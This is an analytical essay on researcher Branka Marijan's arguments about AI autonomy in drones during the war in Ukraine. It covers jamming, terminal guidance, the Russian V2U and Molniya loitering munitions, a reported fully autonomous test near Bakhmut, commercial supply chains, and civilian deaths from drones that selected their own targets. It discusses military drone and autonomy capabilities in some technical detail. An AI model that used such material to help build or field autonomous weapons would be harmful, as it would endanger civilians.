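# Branka Marijan on drones and AI autonomy in the war in Ukraine

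## Who Branka Marijan is and what the argument about Ukraine says

Branka Marijan studies how emerging technologies affect armies and security, and leads the work on that subject as a senior researcher at Project Ploughshares, the Canadian Council of Churches' institute for peace research. Marijan holds a doctorate in conflict and security from the Balsillie School of International Affairs and, according to Project Ploughshares' staff page *Branka Marijan*, has also studied post-war societies and security-force reform. The Munk School's profile *Branka Marijan* lists a lectureship in global affairs at the University of Toronto. By March 2022, Marijan had followed the UN talks on autonomous weapons for more than seven years. Ploughshares has worked for disarmament since 1976, so Marijan writes as an advocate as well as an analyst.

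Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Both armies have since relied heavily on small drones to scout and to attack soldiers, armour and artillery. *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, in The National Interest, says these drones helped destroy thousands of pieces of Russian equipment. Marijan argues that AI enters weapons through small upgrades to machines like these, which armies already own. Marijan was still making this point in May 2026, telling The Verge that the systems in question were "existing platforms that had degrees of autonomy in them". Project Ploughshares' *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2026) reprinted the remark.

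The argument comes down to four claims:

1. Pressure to win brings immature autonomy into use. An army that is doing badly reaches for software that may not be ready.
2. The technology spreads through commercial parts and firms. Much of it comes from civilian markets, where almost anyone can buy it.
3. Civilians bear the errors. When software mistakes one object for another, the people nearby pay for it.
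4. Only international rules can set limits. An army has little reason to hold back alone, so the limits have to bind its rivals too.

Marijan came closest to putting all four in one place five weeks into the war, in Scientific American's *AI-Influenced Weapons Need Better Regulation*, though they are not equally strong there. Marijan's statement that some of these weapons "will invariably hit the wrong targets" is a forecast, not a report of an actual strike. On commercial technology, Marijan offers little more than a worry that private developers do not see what armies could do with their tools. The call for rules needs a further step, because someone could grant that untested weapons spread and kill the wrong people, and still think that stricter testing at home would do more good than a treaty that Russia can hold up. Marijan replies that the states with the most advanced militaries have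 resisted any constraint, and that the United States and its allies write their norms without talking much to potential adversaries.

### The terms

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, here usually an aircraft, controlled by a remote pilot or onboard software. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap drone, often carrying explosives, that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. A loitering munition circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike, whereas an ordinary armed drone releases its weapon and can fly home. Electronic warfare means jamming or faking the radio and satellite signals that drones need for control and navigation. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen.

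"Autonomous weapon" is hard to define, and the definition affects how much of the war in Ukraine counts. The term usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. That wording follows a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council by the special rapporteur Christof Heyns, as Righetti (2018) recounts. In *5 Misconceptions About Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Marijan and Jaramillo (2020) adopted a similar definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets independently. Marijan's own wording in Scientific American is looser. It covers weapons that look for a class of targets and then attack a specific person or object within it "with little human control", which allows for some control. A loitering munition that proposes a target and waits two seconds for an operator to press a button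 falls outside Heyns's definition and perhaps inside Marijan's.

The remaining terms are military, legal and diplomatic. A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. Meaningful human control is the standard that a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop an attack, not merely approve it. International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, including the duties to spare civilians and limit incidental harm. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the forum where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

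### One strike, three kinds of drone

Suppose a Ukrainian crew hears of a Russian supply truck on a road that runs past farmhouses, and sends a drone after it.

If the drone is remotely piloted, a human makes every important decision. The pilot finds the truck on the video feed, judges whether it is military, checks who is standing near it, chooses to attack and steers the drone to the target. If a child steps onto the road, the pilot can turn away in the last second. The weak point is the radio link, because if a jammer cuts it on the final approach, the pilot sees nothing and the drone probably misses.

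With terminal guidance, the pilot does the same searching and judging, then marks the truck on the screen. The software then tracks the truck and flies the last stretch, even if the link drops. A human has still decided which truck to hit and whether to hit it, but may lose the chance to reverse that decision. If the link is gone and the child steps onto the road, nobody can call the drone off. This matters more the longer the last stretch takes, since more can change on the road in half a minute than in two seconds.

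The crew of an autonomous weapon chooses an area, a period of time and a class of target, such as military trucks, before launching it. The software compares the camera's images with patterns it learned in training, then selects and attacks a vehicle that no person has looked at. The crew chose the target class before anyone knew what would be on the road, so the obvious risk is that the weapon attacks a farmer's truck of a similar shape. The crew can reduce this risk by choosing an empty stretch of front and a short time window. This still involves human judgement about where to attack and what kind of target to look for, but nobody judges the particular vehicle.

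All three drones could share an airframe. Marijan wrote in Scientific American that "a few lines of code and new sensors" can make the difference between a system under human control and an autonomous one. This complicates regulation, because inspecting a drone from the outside reveals very little about which kind it is.

Decision-support software makes human control less clear even when a pilot flies the drone. If software picks the truck out of a hundred vehicles and sends the crew its position, the pilot still chooses, but from a list the software made. Marijan returned to this worry in the spring 2026 issue of Project Ploughshares' *The Ploughshares Monitor*, writing that the human "remains nominally in charge" while software narrows the options.

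CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that humans still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones two years into the war. Terminal guidance matches what some of the pilots say they will accept. One of them, Danylo, of Ukraine's 108th Territorial Defense Brigade, said in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, that AI can assist with targeting once a human has identified the threat. Vasyl, of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, warned there against leaving targeting entirely to algorithms.

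Accounts differ on whether autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine. Fortune (2023) described "drone hunters" at work there that could track and disable incoming drones without an operator, while loitering munitions still needed a human to start the attack. Almost three years later, Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, asked why full autonomy had not appeared. The two accounts probably mean different things by autonomy. A drone hunter that disables other drones raises few of the questions that the truck beside the farmhouses does. Marijan (2023), in *Military AI and civilian protection*, was careful on this point too, writing that it was not clear whether the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition used in Libya before the invasion, could select a target without its operators.

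### What Marijan held before the invasion

Marijan had written about drones before 2022. In December 2019, Project Ploughshares published Marijan's report on drone use by nonstate groups, and in August 2020 it published a call for new export rules. Two longer texts followed that November.

In the earlier one, Marijan and her Ploughshares colleague Cesar Jaramillo answered five arguments they had met at the CCW. Some people held that the worry was about complex machines in the distant future. Marijan and Jaramillo replied that it was about unreliable systems that someone could assemble already, or soon. When others held that nobody could define an autonomous weapon, the two pointed to the Red Cross definition. They did not believe that only armies at war would use such weapons, and expected nonstate groups, authoritarian governments, police and border agencies to get them too. They also rejected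 the claim that machines would behave more ethically than soldiers. They argued that a more accurate weapon can still strike a badly chosen target, and that a court can hold a soldier responsible but not a machine.

The last argument was that the benefits outweigh the risks. They agreed that better targeting could save civilian lives, but said an army could have that precision and still leave the choice of target to a person. The risks they listed were hacking and accidents, including the danger that an enemy mistakes a software error for a deliberate attack. They also warned of automation bias, the human tendency to trust technology too much, which they expected to grow as people made decisions further in time and space from the strike.

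Three weeks later, Project Ploughshares published *The third drone age* (2020), also by Marijan. Azerbaijan's drones had just done serious damage to Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Agnes Callamard, a former UN special rapporteur, had described a "second drone age" in which more advanced drones spread to states and armed groups. Marijan saw a third coming, in which drones have significant autonomy, and pointed to some early signs. The Turkish firm STM was about to deliver 500 Kargu loitering munitions to the Turkish military, and its chief executive claimed they had facial recognition. The Houthis in Yemen had reportedly used loitering munitions against Saudi air defences. Militaries were testing swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other and so do not need a vulnerable link to a human operator.

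In that remark about swarms, Marijan had already given the reason why jamming favours autonomy, but was discussing a technology still in testing rather than the cheap single drones later used in large numbers over Ukraine. Marijan was blunter about export rules, and wanted them to cover commercial components too. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, restricts exports of large armed drones. The United States had just reinterpreted it to allow exports of larger models, and commercial drones faced even fewer restrictions.

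The two texts differ slightly on timing. The first warns of systems that someone could build today, while the second places the new era "still some time in the future", with a chance to regulate before it arrives. These views are compatible, since a few crude autonomous weapons could exist long before autonomy becomes normal. But the second text clearly expresses hope that regulation could come first, and the war took much of that hope away. By March 2022 Marijan was calling Russia's aggression a test case for how AI-fuelled warfare would proceed.

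Most of the argument was therefore in place before the invasion, and a sceptic may say with some justification that Marijan interpreted the war to fit it. But part of the argument was a prediction. Ten days before the invasion, Marijan (2022) wrote in *Beyond Ukraine* that rising tension might lead states to fast-track autonomous systems, and that immature ones could cause accidents, though this prediction concerned the United States and Russia. The war also added a case that fits less well with the 2020 texts, which expected autonomous weapons to attract authoritarian governments and armed groups. Ukraine is neither. It is an invaded state with strong reasons to want anything that works, and an argument for restraint has to hold for it too.

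### The texts from 2022 to 2026

Marijan has since made the case in short articles and talks. Over the years, their focus has shifted from the drone itself to investors, command software and data centres.

- 14 February 2022: *Beyond Ukraine*, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), on military AI in the rivalry between the United States and Russia.
- 30 March 2022: the Scientific American article, on the invasion as a test case.
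- 14 February 2023: Leiden University's *LUCIR Lecture* (2023), in The Hague, on AI in warfare and the protection of civilians; *Military AI and civilian protection* is an edited excerpt.
- 23 September 2024: Project Ploughshares' *Startup culture and future wars*, on commercial drones and the habits of technology firms.
- 9 December 2024: *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, for Project Ploughshares, on the human role in attacks.
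- 17 June 2025: *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, for Project Ploughshares, on who is really in control.
- 17 June 2025: *Q&A: AI in decision support systems*, on software that advises commanders.
- 29 September 2025: *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation*, on private investors in military technology.
- Winter 2025: *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, in Project Ploughshares' *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2025), a call to rein in autonomous weapons.
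- Spring 2026: *The Autonomous Conductor?*, in Project Ploughshares' quarterly, on Svod, a Russian system that pools drone and sensor data for commanders in Ukraine.
- Summer 2026: *Military AI Puts Middle Powers to the Test*, on what states such as Canada can do without Washington or Beijing, part of a project with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence.
- Summer 2026: *When Everything Becomes Dual-use*, with Jessica Stewart, in the same issue of Project Ploughshares' quarterly, on civilian infrastructure as a military target.

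## How battlefield pressure and jamming push drones towards autonomy

Marijan argues that pressure brings immature autonomy into use, because a struggling army wants new technology and can add autonomy to weapons it already owns. In her account, the software is error-prone and opaque, so some of these weapons hit the wrong targets or escalate a conflict.

Most of this comes from the Scientific American article, but the accident that escalates comes from Marijan's piece for CIGI. As an example of opacity, Marijan cited the US Air Force, which used AI for the first time to help identify targets in a live operation in September 2021, according to Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. Marijan noted that the Air Force had disclosed little about any casualties or the data used to single them out. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the software had been wrong.

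One step does not always lead to the next. A desperate army may still distrust the software, and a soldier may catch a mistake before anyone gets hurt. Both happened in Ukraine, at least for a while.

### The KUB-BLA

Marijan illustrated the first step with Russia's KUB-BLA, a loitering munition that "has the ability to identify targets using AI". One had crashed in Ukraine that March without exploding. According to Fortune (2022), the drone flew itself to an area and circled for up to 30 minutes while an operator watched its video. Some versions reportedly had software that searched for particular kinds of target, but the operator still chose whether to attack.

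In *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS traced the claim that the KUB-BLA drone uses AI to two press releases cited by WIRED magazine. Both came from Kalashnikov, whose subsidiary makes the drone. One advertised image recognition for farms and industry and never mentioned the KUB-BLA. According to the other, from the drone's launch in 2019, an operator enters the target's coordinates or they come from a "payload targeting image". Allen pointed out that this phrase fits many weapons with no advanced AI. An executive at Rostec, the state company that partly owns Kalashnikov, had also called the KUB-BLA a Russian analogue of Israel's Orbiter 1K, whose operators pick targets from a video feed.

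Allen's best argument was that Kalashnikov, which was promoting the KUB-BLA to foreign buyers and boasting about its use in Ukraine, would hardly have kept quiet about AI targeting. This is an argument from silence, and Allen conceded that Russia could have upgraded the drone before the invasion, but nobody had produced evidence that it had. Marijan wrote only that the KUB-BLA had the ability, not that Russia had used that ability, but the evidence for the ability was also thin, which made the drone a poor example.

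Its successor, the KUB-2, fits better. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that it first appeared in combat in January 2025, almost three years after Marijan's article, and that Russia markets an export version with AI-enabled guidance, though this may mean only terminal guidance.

Allen did not expect Russia to hold back for long. Software that recognises military vehicles needs training images taken in conditions close to combat, which are scarce in peacetime, and the war was now supplying them. Some kinds of autonomy did not need modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, can loiter for hours and then attack any enemy radar whose emissions it detects. An army that wanted autonomous weapons therefore mainly had to be willing to let them select and attack targets without human approval.

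### How jamming moves the pilot's work on board

The Scientific American article does not mention jamming. Marijan touched on the point in 2020, in the remark about swarms, but other analysts made the case that jamming pushes ordinary drones in Ukraine towards autonomy. Allen forecast for CSIS in 2022 that if the war dragged on, both sides would field more jammers, and Russia would then want drones that depended less on a pilot.

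Three years later *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS report by Allen's colleague Kateryna Bondar, described how this had gone. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. A jammer drowns out a drone's signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units use large jammers to cover wide areas and place small ones, with a radius of 200 to 300 metres, around valuable equipment.

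Navigation was the first task developers moved onto the drone itself. The simplest version works like a car's cruise control. When jamming hits a drone fitted with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, the pilot can lock its height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the jammed area. Long-range drones face a harder problem because they must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres deep along the Russian border. Some work out their position by comparing what their sensors detect with stored satellite and terrain data.

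Terminal guidance came next. It gets past the small jammers, because the pilot can mark the target from outside their reach.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to go beyond terminal guidance. If a large jammer breaks the link before the pilot has found anything to attack, that guidance is no help, because there is no marked target to fly to. Only a drone that selects its own target can still attack. Software then takes over the choice of target as well as the steering, so the pressure that produced a fairly modest aid to pilots also pushes towards autonomous weapons.

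The gains seem large. Pilots told Bondar that only 10 to 15 percent of missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed, or 30 to 50 percent for the most skilled pilots. With autonomous navigation the figure rises to 70 or 80 percent, and a unit can often do with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, described a similar rise in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, from 20 to 80 percent in one brigade. These are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison. Even if the true gain were half as big, though, an army short of pilots would still want it.

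### The cable that keeps the pilot

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin glass fibre that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. The pilot can still turn the drone away in the last second. In Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, a Ukrainian electronic warfare commander describes how jamming used to stop Russian drones but fails against these models because they have no radio signal to disrupt.

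Armies could therefore have beaten the jammers while keeping full human control, and to some extent they did. By July 2026 fibre-optic FPV drones were flying around Kharkiv. Russia evidently wanted both fibre-optic and AI versions of the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, since it was testing the fibre-optic version while already using the AI one.

Fibre-optic drones might have slowed the move to autonomy much more if jamming had been the only pressure, but Bondar's interviews for CSIS suggest there were others. A moving vehicle is hard for a pilot to hit manually, especially when the video arrives two or three seconds late. Every fibre-optic flight also needs a skilled pilot, and flying an FPV drone well takes long practice, whereas soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Above all, Russia has many more soldiers, and Ukraine's military wants to take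 its own out of direct combat.

This slightly changes Marijan's first premise. Marijan had in mind an army that is doing badly, and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers fits that description. But jamming causes problems for an army whether it is winning or losing. Russia and Ukraine have both moved towards autonomy through good months and bad ones, so the opponent's countermeasures probably explain more of the shift than fear of defeat does.

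### "A few lines of code"

There is good evidence for Marijan's claim that "a few lines of code and new sensors" can make a weapon autonomous. The Fourth Law's terminal guidance module, a camera and a small computer board, costs between $50 and $100 and fits into the front of an ordinary FPV drone. Another firm, ZIR System, sells a unit the size of a bar of soap that detects targets from a kilometre away. Bondar found in the CSIS interviews that such firms rely heavily on open-source software and design their modules to fit many kinds of drone. This matches Marijan's description of AI arriving through existing platforms.

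Bondar told Nover in an interview for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that a drone with one chip to recognise targets and another to fly it can in principle find and attack something by itself. The parts already existed, but Ukrainian units chose not to let them work together without a person.

Autonomy still faces technical obstacles. ZIR's unit takes several weeks to a month to fit to a new type of drone. The Kyiv Independent also reported that computing power is a problem. Chatbots run in distant data centres, but a drone needs autonomy most when it has lost its communications link, so the model has to run on hardware the drone can carry. Cameras are another limit, because most of the huge amount of footage Ukraine has collected since 2022 comes from cheap analogue ones. Bondar told the paper that software trained on this footage can tell a tank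 from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Azhnyuk thought full autonomy was already feasible in a one-off demonstration, but that mass deployment was still a long way off.

Building a drone that attacks something by itself is cheap, but building one that attacks the right thing is much harder. Marijan's phrase is accurate, but it covers only the first kind of drone. If anything, this makes the worry worse, because the kind an army can get quickly is indiscriminate.

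The phrase is also misleading about how many drones use AI. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly two million drones of all kinds and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. The Kyiv Independent reported that terminal guidance had become fairly standard on FPV drones by 2025, but compared it to the focus tracking on a decent camera.

### Mistakes that people caught

Bondar found in early 2025 that autonomous weapons were not yet on the battlefield. Software recognised objects, tracked them and flew drones for parts of the route, but people confirmed the strikes and could override the machine.

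The software did make the kind of mistake Marijan expected. Bondar told Nover that it once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, because a person was checking, and the soldiers who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Every branch of the military that Bondar spoke to said much the same. The rate of false positives was still far too high. Bondar said Ukraine kept people in the loop as a safety measure, and that ethics had little to do with it. The country had no regulation limiting military AI.

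Bondar also agreed with Marijan about opacity, and warned in the CSIS report that "black-box" models behave unpredictably in combat. Decoys make this worse, since both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery to fool software and pilots.

Marijan was right that such systems are error-prone and opaque. But Marijan expected competitive pressure to push them into use anyway, and for about three years the errors mostly held Ukraine back from using them, since soldiers at the front have good reason to distrust a weapon that may attack them.

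That reason has limits, because the mistake that alarmed Ukrainian units involved one of their own. A crew has much less reason to stop using software that misidentifies a civilian on the far side of the front, and may never learn of the mistake. Ukraine is more careful with its long-range drones, which spend hours over Russian towns. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let them choose their own targets.

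### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported an earlier and much bolder experiment, citing the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. As Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarised it, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

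Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no connection of any kind once they were in what he called "Terminator Mode", so there was no video of the attack, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. That the drones killed anyone is inferred from a later search by piloted drones, which found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

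The only source for this story is Kokhanovskyy, who builds drones, wants Ukraine to loosen its rules, and is now working on a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Something else could have killed the people whose bodies lay on that heavily contested stretch of front, and without video nobody can rule that out. The story is technically plausible, though, since Azhnyuk considered one-off demonstrations feasible. The test probably happened roughly as Kokhanovskyy described, but his account is weak evidence for the details.

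Even taken at face value, the test did not show that the software could tell a soldier from anyone else, because the drones had orders to attack whatever they found. Kokhanovskyy's team avoided this difficult distinction by picking a place where they presumably hoped everyone was an enemy.

The test also seems to conflict with Ukraine's stated policy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Bondar had found no regulation a year earlier, only a government white paper without legal force. The rule may be newer than Bondar's interview, or it may be a military instruction and not a law. The test broke the rule if it was already in force in 2024.

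The test is the clearest Ukrainian case, among those relevant to Marijan's argument, of an army trying out immature autonomy under pressure. But Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it. Although the maker thought the trial was a success, pressure alone did not make it routine practice.

### Autonomy by late 2026

Russia seems to have been the first to use autonomous drones regularly. In February 2025 its new V2U loitering munition appeared over the Sumy region. Ukraine's military intelligence says the V2U can search for and select targets with AI, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who has examined the wreckage, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day by mid-May. Not all of those flights were autonomous, because a pilot can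 also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile phone network.

The AI version of the Molniya carries a camera and a computer but no control antenna, and it navigates, searches and attacks without an operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). In July 2026, Ukraine announced its first confirmed interception of one. The outlet also reported that both armies were by then testing autonomous target selection in combat.

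Ukraine's own drones have also moved towards autonomy, though the public evidence mostly concerns terminal guidance. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in June that a growing share of them can lock onto a target without a live link to a pilot, which makes Russia's $1.5 million jammers of little use against them. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of the Khartiia brigade describe the Bumblebee, an American-made drone that picks out a target from a stored set and can work with or without a pilot. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person approves the target it picks.

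The pressure towards autonomy continues even after drones stop depending on radio. Defenders who can no longer jam a drone have to shoot it down, which Ukraine now does with interceptor drones. Russia has trained the V2U to dodge them in response. Ukrainian developers therefore want more software in the interceptors, because it can react to a swerving target faster than a pilot can. At this stage, the need for speed drives autonomy as much as jamming does. An interceptor that attacks only other drones is far easier to justify morally, but the same firms are likely to apply what they learn to other weapons.

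In late November, Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* described Russian drones and missiles that keep homing in on a target after they lose their link. It also said that Ukrainian intelligence had reported drones and cruise missiles able to choose what to attack. Nearly everything known about autonomy in Russian weapons comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have an interest in presenting those weapons as reckless. But they also have wreckage from the weapons, which is better evidence than the press releases behind the KUB-BLA story.

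Marijan gave no dates in 2022, but wrote as if the change were already under way. By this record, the change took about three more years. In 2026, Bateman and Feldstein still asked why full autonomy had not appeared, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, still treated the end of human targeting as a future danger. Autonomous weapons exist in this war, but people still choose most of the targets.

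### Wrong targets and escalation

Marijan's forecast that some of these weapons would hit the wrong targets has probably come true, although it is hard to prove for any one strike. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region, apparently after detecting vehicles outside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. In the Long War Journal analysis, John Hardie gave two possible explanations if the targets were civilian and the drones did select them. The software may be unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. Only the first would be the kind of error Marijan predicted. The same uncertainty applies to a strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which a Molniya that had reportedly chosen its own target killed three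 people.

None of the incidents above is known to have widened the war, so accidental escalation remains undemonstrated. That may not count for much against Marijan, because the CIGI article was about the United States and Russia, two nuclear powers that are not fighting each other. A drone that attacks the wrong target could start a crisis between them. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so one more wrongly chosen target gives neither side much room to escalate. The fighting has tested Marijan's claims about pressure and error fairly well, but it could hardly have tested the claim about escalation.

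## How the technology spreads through commercial drones, start-ups and combat testing

Marijan sees Ukraine as a testing ground for armies and firms, and says other countries pick up both the weapons and the way of working that produced them. *Startup culture and future wars*, which Project Ploughshares published in autumn 2024, makes this argument most fully. It begins with the small, cheap quadcopters (drones with four rotors) that now fly over Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar. Most of these come from outside the arms industry and rely heavily on civilian technology.

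### From the shop to the front

The Chinese company DJI has more than 70 percent of the world market for consumer drones. It has publicly opposed the use of its drones in war, and in April 2022 it suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine. Both armies kept flying them, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced that it had recently bought about 8,200 of DJI's Mavic drones, presumably from resellers. A manufacturer evidently can do little to prevent military use once its products are on general sale. Soldiers use Mavics to scout and to direct artillery fire. Marijan cited the journalist David Hambling, who wrote that this made artillery "five to ten times as effective".

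Many other drones are home-made. Marijan described shop clerks and experienced engineers assembling them with support from the Ukrainian government and private companies. In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, wrote that Ukrainians were the first to turn commercial racing drones into FPV attack drones, at about $400 each. Russia copied the idea and was soon building more of them than Ukraine. Pettyjohn thought the commercial parts made copying easy and kept either side from gaining a lasting advantage.

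Marijan also worries that militaries are adopting the habits of technology firms, which develop products in short cycles, release them early and fix them later. Armies traditionally buy slowly and with a lot of paperwork. Marijan saw the United States moving towards the firms' approach with Replicator, a programme to field "small, smart, cheap, and many" drones against China. The Pentagon expected to spend about $500 million on it in 2024 and a similar amount in 2025. At a defence technology summit in January 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", but added that the United States would never break the law. Marijan quoted the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who called the slogan "a tragic motto for military operations".

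### Palantir and the investors

In the 2023 Leiden lecture, Marijan said that private companies as well as states were supplying Ukraine with military AI, and named the American data-analysis firm Palantir. Armies in the war were using AI to identify targets and assess damage, and to predict how much ammunition they would need and which equipment needed repair. Marijan did not specify which of these jobs Palantir's software did, so the example shows little more than that a private firm was involved.

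Two years later Marijan wrote about the investors who finance such firms. Project Ploughshares' *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that venture capital investment in defence reached $31 billion in 2024, a third more than the year before. Venture capitalists fund young companies that they hope will grow rapidly, and drones and AI appeal to them because a start-up can sell the same technology to armies and civilians. Attitudes in Silicon Valley had also changed. In 2019, after employees protested, Google let its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, lapse. By 2025, Marijan wrote, technology executives were comfortable with military work and some openly embraced it.

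Marijan objects that investors reward promises. A start-up has to win a production contract before its backers lose patience, which, according to Tech Policy Press, pushes companies to exaggerate what their products can do. Governments that buy hastily under pressure from lobbyists and investors may then get a weapon that malfunctions and harms civilians. Marijan would still allow private investment, but the article recommends that defence ministries test firms' claims properly and demand transparency. It also suggests that NATO, the European Union and Canada share guidelines so that they do not compete by lowering standards.

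Ukraine is a slightly awkward example for this argument, because combat quickly exposes exaggerated claims about drones. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) says the most competitive Ukrainian firms are in constant contact with combat units, which modify drones in their own workshops and report problems almost at once. A company whose drones don't do what it promised will soon lose customers. A government at peace has no such check, so the investor problem is probably worse in Ottawa or Washington than in Kyiv. But soldiers mainly report on whether a drone works, and a weapon that works well for its crew can still be dangerous to everyone else.

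### Mines dropped from drones

In *Startup culture and future wars*, Marijan described the harm from mines more fully than any other. Ukrainian engineers have developed a fuse that lets drones drop mines that arm themselves after landing. These are generally anti-vehicle mines, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits only anti-personnel mines. Russia uses both kinds extensively, including an anti-personnel mine whose seismic sensors can set it off when someone steps close to it.

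According to Marijan, anti-vehicle mines alone had killed about 1,000 Ukrainian civilians, most of them people returning to mined farms. These deaths show that such mines remain a danger after the fighting has moved on, but Marijan did not attribute them to mines dropped by drones, so they are little evidence of how much drones have added to that danger. Marijan also feared for arms control. Support was growing for a norm against anti-vehicle mines, and a cheap new way of laying them gives armies a reason to resist it.

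None of this requires AI, since a person can fly the drone and the mine needs only a fuse and a sensor. The only harm in the essay that clearly involves AI is Israel's use of AI-generated target lists in Gaza, which concerns neither Ukraine nor drones. Marijan had good evidence in 2024 that fast, improvised innovation was hurting Ukrainian civilians, but much less evidence that AI was. The distinction matters for policy because a treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to restrict drone-laid mines.

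### What Ukraine added

The technology was spreading well before 2022. In the Leiden lecture, Marijan cited the use of the Kargu-2 in Libya as proof that smaller states could get such technology. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, reports that venture capital investment in American defence start-ups doubled between 2019 and 2022, so most of that growth cannot have been a response to the war. Some of the technology also came into the war from outside, such as the long-range Shahed drones that Iran pioneered and Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities since late 2022.

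The war mostly added scale and speed. According to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine made and deployed four million drones in 2025. There is also some evidence that Ukraine's methods are spreading to other countries. Zagorodnyuk wrote that the United States and its allies were studying how Ukraine stops mass drone attacks, and in some cases using its methods to protect American bases in the Middle East. The quadcopters in Sudan and Myanmar are weaker evidence, because fighters there could have bought them on the same civilian market without learning anything from Ukraine.

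Analysts disagree about how much these drones have changed war. Pettyjohn judged in March 2024 that their effect was evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Drones made artillery more accurate but could not replace it, because an FPV drone carries about three pounds of explosive and the standard American artillery shell contains almost 24. Pettyjohn's test was demanding: a revolution has to fundamentally change how war is fought, often by multiplying an army's combat power tenfold or more.

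Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argued in an April 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, that a revolution was under way. Drone units made up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and caused over 80 percent of enemy casualties. Russia had largely given up attacking in large formations, because drones spotted and struck troops before they could gather. Zagorodnyuk used a different test for a revolution, whether established ways of fighting had stopped working, and did not claim that drones made artillery redundant. The articles were also written two years apart during the war, so they conflict less than their titles suggest.

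Marijan's claim does not depend on who is right, since a weapon can spread widely without being revolutionary. More importantly, Pettyjohn and Zagorodnyuk agree about autonomy. Pettyjohn found few if any fully autonomous drones in the war, though this could change within a year or two, and Zagorodnyuk still considered such weapons immature in 2026. People flew most of the drones that had spread so fast by then.

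### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), reported that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. It was one of the Molniyas without a control antenna and flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

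Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, in the wreckage of these drones. One was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and examine the code, which they said showed what the drone had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sends the drone to a place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks out an object there, such as a propane tank.

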